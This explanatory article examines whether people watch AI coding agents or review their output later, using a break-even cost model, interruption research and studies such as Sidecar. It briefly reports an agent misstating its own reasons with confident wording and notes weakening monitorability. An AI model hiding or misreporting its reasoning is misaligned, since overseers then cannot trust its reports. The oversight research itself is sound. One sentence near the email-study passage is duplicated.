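# How agent speed and token pricing shape whether people watch AI agents or review their work later

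## The choice between watching an agent and leaving it

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files, over many steps. Software developers use agents more than anyone else, and the best data on how people supervise agents come from software work. Anyone who gives an agent a task has to choose whether to watch it work or leave and check the result afterward. The length of the run, its price, and the effort of checking all affect that choice.

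The model inside an agent reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Under usage-based billing, vendors charge for the tokens consumed, while a flat subscription costs the same every month. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. Latency is the time the user waits for the agent to respond or finish.

Partway through a turn, an agent may stop at a permission prompt, a request that the user approve or refuse one action, such as deleting a folder or installing a package. An auto-approve setting lets actions run without these prompts. One reason to turn it on is approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many prompts. How often an agent stops is largely up to its developers. This is the central claim of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the site of Columbia University's Knight Institute,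 which argues that even a very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers require it to consult the user before each action.

### The same task, watched and unwatched

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair the checkout page of an online shop, which charges sales tax twice on discounted orders.

When she supervises live, she keeps the agent's window open and reads along, ready to stop it. After two minutes the agent opens an old invoicing module that the shop no longer uses. She stops it and types one sentence naming the right file. Later she approves a permission prompt to run the test suite. Eight minutes after her first message the bug is fixed, and she has done nothing else in that time.

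If she delegates the task and reviews it later, she sends the same request and turns to a design document. The agent opens the same dead module, finds something that resembles the bug, and changes it. The tests pass because none of them covers discounted orders. The agent then submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes for someone to review before they are merged into the main code. She gets to it twenty minutes later, takes a while to remember what she had asked for, notices that the agent changed the wrong file, and sends it back. She has paid for useless tokens and the checkout is still broken, but she has written another page of the design document. If the agent had stopped at a permission prompt while she was writing, it would have sat idle until she looked. Some companies build background agents for this way of working, which run unattended, usually on a remote machine, and hand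 back finished work.

### A break-even model

The following inequality is this reference's own illustration. Its numbers are assumptions, and its use is to show which quantities matter and in which direction they push. Watching pays when

w·T < w·s + d·p·L

Here w is the value of the person's time per minute and T is the length of the run in minutes. The switching cost s is the time and attention, in minutes, lost in leaving one task for another and then picking the first up again. The chance that the agent takes a wrong turn is p, the chance that a watching person catches it is d, and L is the loss avoided by catching it early. The left side is the cost of watching, and the right side is the cost of leaving, which is the switch plus the expected damage that a watcher would have prevented. The cost of the final check cancels, assuming the person checks the result either way.

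Dividing by w gives the break-even length, the longest run worth watching:

T* = s + d·p·L / w

Take w = $1.50 a minute ($90 an hour), s = 5 minutes, p = 0.2 and d = 0.5. Let L be $20, with $5 for wasted tokens and the rest for ten minutes of the developer's time spent on cleanup. Then d·p·L is $2, the value of about 1.3 minutes of her time, and the break-even run length is about 6.3 minutes. A four-minute run costs $6 to watch and $9.50 to leave, so she should stay. The eight-minute checkout repair costs $12 to watch and $9.50 to leave, so on these odds she should have left, even though the agent did go wrong this time.

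The time lost in switching tasks accounts for five of those 6.3 minutes. With these numbers, people sit through short runs mainly to avoid losing that time, and much less because they might catch errors.

| Change from the base example | Break-even |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 minutes |
| L rises to $200 | 18.3 minutes |
| L rises to $2,000 | 138 minutes |
| w rises to $4.50 a minute | 5.4 minutes |
| s falls to 1 minute | 2.3 minutes |
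| d falls to 0.1 | 5.3 minutes |

L rises steeply when nobody can undo the action. A developer can restore an edited file in seconds, but she cannot recall an email to ten thousand customers. Under the model, she would have to watch continuously for more than two hours when L is $2,000, which is hardly realistic. A permission prompt just before the dangerous step takes less of her time, since she only has to return for the one moment when L is large. In *Slow AI* (2025), the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen similarly recommends that an agent on a long job start without waiting for the user to approve its plan, even if this wastes some tokens, but wait for the user's agreement before taking destructive, irreversible actions.

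Other agents waiting for attention raise w. If two more agents sit idle until the developer answers them, each minute she spends watching this one holds up three pieces of work, and tripling w cuts the break-even to 5.4 minutes. Strictly, part of L is her own time and should triple too, which makes the break-even 6.1 minutes. Either way, the break-even cannot fall below s, the time lost in switching. Reducing s would do more to make leaving worthwhile, for instance if the other agents work on the same project and she can move between them without having to recall a different context.

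The model treats p as fixed, which is its weakest assumption, because a longer run offers more chances to go wrong. Suppose wrong turns arrive at a steady rate of 0.03 a minute. The expected number over the run is then 0.03·T, and the condition for watching becomes

(w − 0.03·d·L)·T < w·s

When L is $20, this makes little difference, and the break-even is 6.25 minutes. Once L reaches $100, the bracket falls to zero and watching is worthwhile however long the run lasts. That conclusion depends on d staying at one half for hours, which research on attention gives good reason to doubt.

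### How long people will wait

The usual reference points for computer delays are 0.1 seconds, one second and ten seconds. According to Nielsen's *Time Scales of UX* (2024), users feel they produced a result themselves if it appears within 0.1 seconds, and delays under one second don't break their flow of thought. They can keep their attention on the goal for about ten seconds. After that they start thinking about other things and have to reorient themselves when the computer responds. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces the thresholds to Robert Miller of IBM and to later work by Stuart Card and colleagues.

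Miller (1968), in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, argued that efficiency drops suddenly at certain points as delays grow, because a person working on a problem holds its parts in short-term memory and loses them when attention goes elsewhere. For some tasks, then, a ten-second system may be no better for the user than a five-minute one. If that is right, cutting an agent's turn from five minutes to one saves four minutes of w·T but doesn't restore anything like a conversation. Miller also thought people tolerate a delay much better after a "closure", the sense of having completed a step. People probably get that sense from sending off a well-specified task, but not from answering a permission prompt in the middle of other work.

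These thresholds rest on less evidence than their fame suggests. Miller called the figures "the best calculated guesses" of a behavioral scientist and asked for studies with practiced users on real work. Nielsen's 2024 article restates the limits without new data. There is better support for the general claim that productivity rises as response times fall, which Shneiderman found in a 1984 review of the experiments then available. He also found that errors increase when responses come too fast or too slowly. In a chatbot experiment described in NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with answers delayed by two, nine or twenty seconds. Participants with the two-second delay rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did. An agent's turn takes much longer than twenty seconds, so the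 result does not carry over to waits of several minutes.

Nielsen argues that agents running for hours have brought back batch processing, in which users handed in a stack of punch cards and collected a printout the next morning. In Nielsen's view, they have also brought back its main difficulty, which is that users forget some of what they wanted before the result arrives.

### What it costs to come back

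The five-minute value for s in the base example is also a guess, though field data make it a reasonable one. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analyzed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, counting a new session after any break of 15 minutes or more. Among sessions with edits, programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% and took more than half an hour in about 30%. Some of that time went to reading and debugging that they might have needed to do anyway, so the figures overstate the delay caused by the break. When programmers returned to the method they had last edited, they were typing again within a minute 35% of the time.

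In *No Task Left Behind*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) shadowed 24 managers, analysts and developers at an outsourcing firm. When people resumed interrupted work on the same day, they did so after 25 minutes and 26 seconds on average. This much-cited figure measures the time they spent on other work, which included more than two other tasks, though it is easy to misread as the time a person needs to refocus. It is relevant here mostly because it shows how a short absence can turn into a long one.

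In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) measured the two quantities separately by logging the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After an email alert, people took nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the applications they had left. Those who had responded to the alert at once then needed another sixteen and a half minutes on average to get back to where they had been. For instant messages, the averages were eight and eleven minutes. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, so no single value of s fits everyone. People also returned sooner to windows that had stayed mostly visible on the screen, which is directly relevant to agents.

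A developer who leaves a running agent has interrupted herself, which may be more disruptive than an outside interruption. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2021) summarizes a study in which programmers believed external interruptions disrupted them more, but self-interruptions were measurably more disruptive. In the shadowing study, absences also averaged longer after self-interruptions (29 minutes) than after external ones (23 minutes), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

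However, *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people worked faster when interrupted. In the study, 48 people, mostly German students, answered office email with and without interruptions from a pretend supervisor. Excluding time spent on the interruptions, interrupted participants took about 20.5 minutes, compared with 22.8 minutes without interruptions, and made no more errors. They also wrote shorter messages and reported more stress, frustration and effort. So people can make up for lost time, at least over twenty minutes of email that requires little memory of what came before. Code requires a good deal of such memory, so I would not expect the same speedup.

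Code requires a good deal of it, and the speedup may well not survive there.

Even very brief interruptions can make people lose their place in a task. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants had to keep their place in a sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they lost it, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate. Other kinds of error did not increase. Quickly approving a permission prompt while working on something else takes about as long as these interruptions.

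All of these studies assume that a task doesn't change while the person is away from it. An agent keeps working, however, and may finish, stall or need an answer at any moment. Pu and colleagues point out that a person who leaves an agent therefore has two things to keep track of, whereas in an ordinary interruption they put one task down and pick up another. That probably makes s larger than in the older studies, but nobody has a good estimate of how much larger.

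### What happens to attention during the watch

The model's other weak point is d. In the 1940s, prompted by radar operators missing targets, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists have since found this decline in vigilance many times, and it is well established for dull displays with rare signals. An agent's output is dense and full of events, so the half-hour figure may not apply to it. People watching an agent may miss things less from boredom than because there is so much text to read.

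In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers of industrial systems automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine for rare failures, a job that people do badly. The operator also gets less practice at the work and so is less prepared to take over when something fails. Bainbridge argued from experience with process plants and cockpits and reported no measurements, but later experiments supported much of her argument about monitoring.

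Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) describes automation complacency as poor monitoring of an automated system, which appears when the operator has other tasks competing for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The evidence comes largely from flight simulators and similar laboratory tasks, but a developer with three agents open also has several tasks competing for attention.

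Both effects mean that d varies. It shrinks as T grows, so the earlier result that watching can be worth its cost at any length no longer holds. It probably also shrinks as agents improve, because a person who has seen forty good runs in a row reads the next one less closely. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected saving from watching falls from $2 to 40 cents a run, while the cost of watching stays the same.

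### Being present, being asked, and catching errors

People use "human in the loop" to mean at least three things. A person may follow the run as it happens, the agent may stop and ask a person for a decision, or a person may notice an error in time to prevent some of the damage. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* draws part of this distinction by listing "approver" and "observer" as separate user roles, but neither role guarantees that the person will notice an error.

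The checkout repair shows that watching an agent and being asked to approve its actions are separate things. The developer watched for eight minutes, and the agent asked her one question, about running the tests, which had nothing to do with the mistake she caught. When she delegated the job, she neither watched nor was asked anything, and she caught the same mistake twenty minutes later, at an extra cost of a few dollars. With auto-approve on, she could have watched the whole run without being asked anything. She could also have answered every prompt from her phone over lunch without seeing the work that led up to it.

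They also differ in how easy they are to measure. A company can estimate presence roughly from its logs and count permission prompts exactly. But an approval rate of nearly 100% is as consistent with a careful person using a reliable agent as with someone who has stopped reading. Estimating d requires knowing which runs contained an error, either by planting errors or by reviewing the finished work. Without that, hours of attendance are poor evidence of supervision. In the base example, the break-even is still five minutes when d is zero, so the developer would be right to sit through a four-minute run even if she had no chance of catching an error.

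## Windsurf's attempt to make agents fast enough to stay with

Cognition makes two products for programmers: Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Devin, an agent that runs in the background. In October 2025 the company was trying to get Windsurf's agent to respond within five seconds, a window that Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) called "arbitrary" in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*. They wanted to keep programmers in flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity.

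Windsurf's developers most wanted to avoid the "Semi-Async Valley of Death", where an agent runs too slowly to hold the user's attention and too briefly for the user to get on with something else. *The 3 Pillars of Autonomy* (Catasta, 2025) gives a first-hand account of this problem at Replit, which makes a coding agent for people who can't program. For several months, Replit's agent ran long enough to break a user's concentration but wasn't autonomous enough to finish a job alone. A company can solve this problem by making its agent faster or more reliable, and Cognition was working on both.

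In the break-even example, staying with an agent was worthwhile for up to about six minutes, so a five-second limit is far stricter than necessary if the aim is only to keep the developer at her desk. But the example ignores whether she stays focused while she waits. If her mind wanders after twenty seconds, she loses the time she spent waiting and some of the time she would have lost by switching tasks, without having done any other work.

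### What 10% a second would mean

Pan and colleagues give a rough estimate that the probability of breaking flow "geometrically increases 10% every second" that a user waits, with a threshold that depends on how complex the request seems. Cognition can observe many people using fast and slow agents, but it published no data to support the estimate, and the wording is ambiguous.

On the simplest reading, a user still in flow has a 10% chance of losing it each second, so the share of users still in flow after t seconds is 0.9^t.

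| Wait | Users still in flow |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 59% |
| 10 seconds | 35% |
| 20 seconds | 12% |
| 60 seconds | 0.2% |

The phrase could also mean that the overall chance of having lost flow grows each second by a tenth of its current value, from a starting value that Pan and colleagues don't give. If it starts at 5%, it reaches 8% after five seconds, 13% after ten, and 100% after about half a minute. At the five-second limit, 92% of users would still be in flow instead of 59%.

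The constant-risk reading has no threshold at five seconds or anywhere else. This fits the word "arbitrary" but not Miller's view that efficiency drops suddenly at certain points. It also implies that more speed helps only when the wait is already short. Cutting a wait from 20 seconds to five raises the share in flow from 12% to 59%, while cutting it from two minutes to one gains almost nothing.

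A developer might send ten requests in a session and wait five seconds for each. If each second of waiting carried a 10% chance of breaking their flow, only about one developer in 200 would get through all ten waits without losing it. Either the 10% figure is too high, or people regain flow so easily that losing it does little harm.

### Where the seconds went

Windsurf's agent often spent more than 60% of its first turn looking for the relevant code. Agents usually search in one of two ways. With embedding search, software indexes the whole codebase beforehand, which makes lookups quick but can give inaccurate results when the answer depends on following a path through several files. With agentic search, the model runs search commands itself and reads the results. This is more flexible, but it commonly takes 10 to 20 sequential rounds and can fill the model's context with tens of thousands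 of irrelevant tokens, which makes its answers worse.

Cognition trained a separate model, SWE-grep, only to search. It runs for at most four rounds, three for exploring and one for the answer, and makes up to eight tool calls in parallel in each round. That allows up to 24 searches while the user waits for three rounds. When Cognition raised the number of parallel searches from four to eight, the model did equally well in four rounds instead of six.

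SWE-grep returns a list of files and line numbers instead of a summary, because a wrong summary could mislead the main model. A list is also easy to score against a known answer. The score combines precision P, the share of the returned code that is relevant, with recall R, the share of the relevant code that the model returned:

F = 1.25·P·R / (0.25·P + R)

This formula weights precision more heavily than recall. A search with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.82, while reversing the figures gives 0.64. Pan and colleagues chose it because irrelevant code harmed the main agent more than missing code did, since the agent could usually find missing code with a few more searches.

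The rest of the gain came from hardware. Cognition runs the models on chips from Cerebras, where SWE-grep generates more than 650 tokens a second and the smaller SWE-grep-mini more than 2,800. The next-fastest model in its comparison, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, ran at 140. Ordinary graphics chips store the model's weights in separate memory and have to move them to the processor for every token (Cerebras, 2026). Cerebras makes one chip out of an entire silicon wafer and puts the memory next to the processing cores.

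Faster search alone could not meet the five-second target. If search takes 60% of a one-minute turn and becomes ten times faster, the turn still lasts about 28 seconds. The main model also had to be faster, and thirteen days later Cognition released a faster one. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) gives a top speed of 950 tokens a second, 13 times that of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, and reports that tasks that used to take more than 20 seconds now finished in under five. At that speed, small delays elsewhere began to matter. Cognition rewrote the parts of Windsurf that check code and run commands, which saved up to two seconds per step. Without that change, the delay from three steps could have used up the five seconds.

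### Faster models, but not always shorter waits

Other companies also wanted faster agents. Willison's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) notes that Cursor, a rival editor, released its own fast model, Composer-1, on the same day. In February 2026 OpenAI followed with a small model for live coding that generates more than 1,000 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) encourages users to interrupt and redirect the model as it works. Codex-Spark trades accuracy for speed. The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* reports that it scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents working at the command line, against 77.3% for the full-size model.

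By August, some users no longer had to accept a weaker model to get high speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that a small group of customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens a second. It was the same model as the standard version but ran up to 14 times faster, on Cerebras chips. GPT-6 Astra got an Ultrafast version about seven weeks later. Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026) describes it as up to eight times faster than the standard version, on Nvidia chips. DoNews' *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast服务层级* (2026), a machine-written news flash, puts its peak at 300 tokens a second, but that figure needs better confirmation.

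Cognition kept its own models at about the same speed. SWE-1.6, released in April 2026, matches SWE-1.5's 950 tokens a second. In a July forum thread, *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence*, a commenter quotes SWE-1.7's launch announcement as giving 1,000 tokens a second.

Whole tasks speed up less than token generation does. On a sample of professional tasks, such as legal and financial documents, Cerebras found that the Ultrafast version of Sol finished 5.6 times faster than the standard one. If generation was 14 times faster throughout, then about 12% of the original time went to other work, such as running tools, which takes up roughly two thirds of the shorter run. Even instant generation would then make these tasks less than nine times faster than with the standard version.

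Faster tokens can help even less with debugging, because they don't make a computer restart any sooner. *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) contrasts the newest Cerebras hardware with a bug hunt by Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Torvalds needed 24 debugging patches and 18 restarts to arrive at a one-line fix, even with AI adding much of the diagnostic code.

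A fast model can also keep users waiting by doing more work. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, found that further training improved the model's results on hard coding problems but also led it to reason for longer, take more steps and check its own work excessively. It generated tokens at the same speed as SWE-1.5, so the extra work meant longer waits. The preview version also relied heavily on terminal commands, and during long runs users had to approve one every 10 to 20 seconds. Baronio and colleagues point out that these users might otherwise have moved on to another task. Instead, they had to stay at the screen, with prompts too frequent for them to stay in flow.

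For long tasks, more speed may even put people in the valley. Cerebras advertises that an hour's work can now take under nine minutes. That clearly helps anyone who would have waited the full hour, but someone who would have spent it on other work now has a nine-minute gap, which is still longer than the six-minute break-even in the earlier example but much harder to fill than an hour.

In June 2026 Cognition renamed Windsurf "Devin Desktop". Cognition's *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* (2026) describes a new default screen, a board that shows all of a user's agents, with the full code editor still available behind it. In *Devin Desktop and the multi-agent future of software engineering*, Wu and Wang (2026) write that engineers' work is "shifting towards agent management". Cognition kept releasing fast models, and the redesign doesn't mean they failed. But less than eight months after announcing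 the five-second target, Cognition had built its main screen for people who run several agents at once, who are unlikely to be absorbed in any one of them.

### Present but unable to read

Even if speed keeps a developer at the screen, she can't read what the agent writes as it appears. A common estimate is that adults silently read English prose at about 240 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, that is a little over five tokens a second.

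| Model | Peak tokens per second | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | 300 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 750 | 140 |
| SWE-1.5 and SWE-1.6 | 950 | 180 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark and SWE-1.7 | 1,000 | 190 |

At 950 tokens a second, an agent produces about 3,600 words in five seconds, enough for 15 minutes of reading. The comparison is crude because much of an agent's output is reasoning that the user may never see or need, and code takes longer to read than prose. But even someone who read five times as fast would fall far behind. That reader would have fallen behind before the speedups too, since Cognition's comparison implies about 73 tokens a second for Sonnet 4.5, already 14 times normal reading speed.

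A faster agent gives her less time to react. In the checkout example, the agent opened the wrong module after two minutes. If everything ran 13 times faster, it would do so after nine seconds and could finish the whole job in well under a minute. She might still spot a wrong file name, but only if she were looking at the right moment. Slowing down to read everything might not help either. Pu and colleagues cite research by Fernandes and colleagues in which long reasoning traces could impair users' performance and leave them poor at judging how well they had done.

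Stopping a fast agent halfway also matters less, at least when the developer can undo its work. If a run takes five seconds, she can let it finish, look at the changes while she still remembers what she asked for, and try again. The best argument for Cognition's approach is probably that she can check many small pieces of work soon after the agent finishes them, without following its every step.

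That only works if she does check. Suppose a change takes two minutes to review properly. Skipping the review would save a fifth of the total time after an eight-minute run, but 96% after a five-second run. Codex-Spark leaves even more of the checking to her, because it doesn't run tests unless she asks.

She also needs the skill to judge what she sees. Catasta argues that staying in the loop with a fast agent takes an expert, because the user must know exactly what to ask for and quickly decide whether to accept a change. In Replit's internal evaluations, more than 30% of individual features were broken when the agent first built them. Replit had relied on users to find such faults by clicking through their apps. The users didn't want to spend time testing, so the company built an automated tester.

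Some evidence suggests that people like fast agents. When Windsurf users compared models without knowing which was which, SWE-1.5 did better than Cognition expected, and Baronio and colleagues attribute this largely to its speed. An early Ultrafast customer at the trading firm Jane Street told OpenAI that the speed made it practical for developers to work alongside the models in a more focused way. The two companies' launch announcements don't report how often users of the fast models stopped a run, caught an error or reviewed the finished code. To find out whether speed helps people catch errors, someone would have to give them the same agent at two speeds, plant errors in its work and count how many they find.

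### Slowing agents down on purpose

Some delay may be useful. Pu and colleagues cite earlier studies of human-AI interaction, which found that deliberate slowdowns can encourage people to reflect and make them less likely to over-rely on automation. Pu and colleagues did not vary an agent's speed themselves, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to someone supervising a long run.

A delay can also backfire. The same review describes a "labor illusion", in which visible signs of computation make people think better of a result regardless of its quality. Similarly, participants in the NYU Tandon chatbot experiment found the quickest answers less thoughtful. A user who takes a pause as a sign of careful work may check less afterward, so it probably matters what she can do during the pause. A short list of the files about to change lets her look for mistakes, which a spinning icon does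 not.

The timing of the pause also matters. Slowing every step would bring back the waits that Cognition worked to remove, but a ten-second pause before the agent emails ten thousand customers, with the message and recipient list on screen, would add little even to a 40-second run.

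## Google DeepMind's study of waits that last minutes

While Cognition tried to cut the wait to five seconds, Pu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied what people could do during waits that last minutes. In October 2026 they defined a "micro-wait" as a wait that is too long to sit through, too short for other serious work, and hard to predict. They interviewed 12 people who use agents every day, built a side panel called Sidecar for use during the wait, and tested it with 16 people who had never seen it.

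### What people do while they wait

The twelve interviewees were four engineers, four designers and four researchers at one large technology company. To avoid general impressions, Pu and colleagues asked them to describe their two or three most recent waits. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and eleven had switched to other work, so most had done both. Seven had turned to their phones or social media. They found it very difficult to predict how long a run would take. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

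They were unhappy with both choices. Watching mostly felt like wasted time, but they spent longer on other tasks than they had intended. Some of those who stayed planned their next request in their heads, but they had nowhere to write it down without opening another tab, and a new chat there had no context from the run in progress.

Developers in a Microsoft study watched much less. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft. These developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and skimmed when they did. They divided the work into small pieces beforehand and reviewed the results afterward. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the small pieces made watching seem unnecessary. The findings may also differ because Pu and colleagues chose people who regularly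 sat through waits, and because "watching" can mean a few glances.

The logs from the Sidecar experiment are better evidence than either set of interviews. Without Sidecar, participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits, although the median wait was only 76 seconds. By the break-even model, almost nobody should have left, since watching for 76 seconds costs $1.90 and leaving costs $9.50. But those figures assume that switching takes five minutes and that errors cause a real loss. One participant texted a partner, which is easy to break off, and a mistake in an assigned lab task does little harm. If the switching time (s) is one minute and the loss from errors (L) is zero, the break-even drops to one minute, and leaving during a 76-second wait makes sense.

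### Two things to keep track of

People who do something else while an agent runs still have to keep it in mind. Six of the 16 participants said they had to interrupt a side task to check whether the agent needed them. One of them said, "your vigilance is everywhere". Another stayed on the agent's tab and picked up a phone instead, to keep the run in view.

A rough calculation shows what the checking can cost. Suppose the developer looks in on the agent every k minutes, each look costs her c minutes of attention, and the run lasts T minutes. She looks about T/k times and finds the result, on average, k/2 minutes after it is ready. If a minute of delay is as costly as a minute of her attention, the total in minutes is

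c·T/k + k/2

which is smallest when k = √(2cT). For the eight-minute checkout repair, with c at half a minute, she should look every 2.8 minutes, and the looks and the delay together cost her another 2.8 minutes. That adds about $4.20 to the $9.50 cost of leaving, while watching still costs $12, so she should now have stayed. A notification would save her the looks, but it would interrupt the design document at a moment she didn't choose.

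### What Sidecar shows and what it cannot do

Sidecar is a browser extension that adds a second chat next to the agent's own, in the same tab. The second chat runs on a small, fast model that reads the conversation, the agent's reasoning trace (the text it writes as it works through the task) and any code or images produced so far. This lets the user ask about the run without interrupting it.

Two short lists appear under the chat. One contains decisions the agent made that the user never specified. For an app that plans a potluck dinner, one such decision might be the formula for how many dishes to prepare. The other contains ideas the user hasn't considered, such as tracking guests' allergies. Clicking a decision opens a card with the code or reasoning behind it.

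Sidecar cannot change the work or send the agent instructions. The user can draft a follow-up request in the panel, but has to move it to the agent's input box to send it. Participants liked this restriction. Some had learned to tell their usual agents not to start coding while the participants were thinking aloud, and six used the panel to keep rough ideas and draft prompts that they could not yet send.

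Participants repeatedly asked to be told how long they would have to wait, and Pu and colleagues also tried to provide estimates. They had a language model predict the length of each run from early signs, but the predictions were inaccurate, tended to be too long, and varied with the model and platform. Sidecar instead uses elapsed time and offers more suggestions as the wait goes on.

### The test with 16 people

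Each participant did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without, and Pu and colleagues varied the order. Eight people made short promotional videos, and eight built small web applications. The waits were about equally long in both conditions. With Sidecar, participants left the agent's tab in only 7 of 63 waits, and they spent 13% of their waiting time on other tabs, compared with 35% without it. Pu and colleagues could not determine from the logs whether participants used their phones, or whether a person on the agent's tab was paying attention.

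Participants then rated both conditions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the medians.

| Survey item | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| Made more progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.004 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.005 |
| Attention drifted away from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.018 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
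| Effort | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.032 |
| Time pressure | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.044 |
| Noticed choices they had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.268 |
| Performance (1 = perfect, 7 = failure) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.751 |
| Frustration | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.877 |

The p-values come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare each person's two ratings. With 11 questions, some differences could easily look significant by chance, so Pu and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits false positives to an expected 5% of the results that pass. The differences in the first five rows pass, but those in effort and time pressure do not.

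Pu and colleagues give no standardized effect sizes, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. Converting each p-value to a z-score and dividing by the square root of the number of participants gives r, an effect size from 0 to 1. For the five results that pass, r is between 0.58 and 0.74, and researchers usually call anything above 0.5 large. But in a study of 16 people, only large effects can pass such a test, so the true effects are probably smaller.

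The rise in mental demand was as clear as any other effect. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking, because it was about their own task. They were less happy about having to interpret suggestions and relate them to the agent's work, especially when a suggestion concerned something several steps ahead or arrived before they had dealt with the last one.

In the break-even model, Sidecar lowers the cost of watching by letting the developer work during part of the wait. If she spends half of each minute on planning she would have had to do anyway, the cost of watching halves and the break-even doubles, from 6.3 minutes to almost 13. It is unclear whether she could keep that up all day, given how much more demanding participants found it after a quarter of an hour.

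The study's setting may have favored Sidecar. All 16 participants worked at a large technology company and knew which condition was new, and five mentioned novelty as a reason for their engagement. They had little at stake in the finished potluck planner, so they may have left the tab more readily than they would have with their own projects. Pu and colleagues tested the panel only as a whole, so a plain side chat without the lists might have kept people on the tab just as well.

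### What watching catches

Watching catches some errors. One interviewee stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But participants mostly described the traces as illegible. An interviewee without a technical background could not judge what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it". A different interviewee regularly didn't notice when a run had finished, even while watching for it.

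Even people who understand what an agent writes may not be able to monitor it well. A developer in the Microsoft study estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded so confident that users could not tell when. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models also indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

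How much a person can see also depends on the task. The video tool showed little more than a spinner and then a finished clip, and participants using it switched away much more than those building web applications, who could watch the code accumulate. The code suited only some of them. Sidecar showed one designer gaps in an algorithm, but she had been happy to leave the algorithm to the agent and would have liked to know where it got the spacing and the font.

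With Sidecar, six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. One saw that it was building a different game from the one they wanted and stepped in. Without the panel, the same person understood what the agent was doing only when they saw the finished screen. In the survey, though, ratings of understanding rose by only half a point. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because the same conversion gives an r of about 0.28 for that item, and a study of 16 people would miss an effect of that size more often than not.

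Participants may also have felt more involved without seeing much more of the agent's work. Many said they paid more attention to the panel than to the code in the main chat, so they relied on a second model to pick out what mattered. If that model overlooks a bad decision or accepts a misleading trace, they may be less likely to notice than if they had read the code. Pu and colleagues did not plant errors or count how many errors participants caught, so their results cannot be used to estimate d, the chance that a watcher catches a wrong turn.

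Catching a wrong turn may also save less than it did in the checkout example, where the developer typed one sentence and the agent went to the right file. Two of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found such corrections inefficient and unreliable, and one of them usually had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Catching the mistake early then saves her the rest of the failed run, but she still has to pay for a new one. The interviews date from mid-2025, and newer agents may respond better to correction.

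### How much time goes to waiting

In early 2025, developers in a trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, spent little of their working time waiting for AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection. AI made them 19% slower. The researchers also labeled screen recordings by activity, at a resolution of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings with AI allowed, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for its output and about 9% reviewing and cleaning it up.

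That 4% is less than two and a half minutes in an hour. One developer said he never waited more than about 20 seconds, while another went on Twitter while he waited. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether waiting contributed to the slowdown. The developers in the study mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, long before companies sold agents meant to run for hours, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

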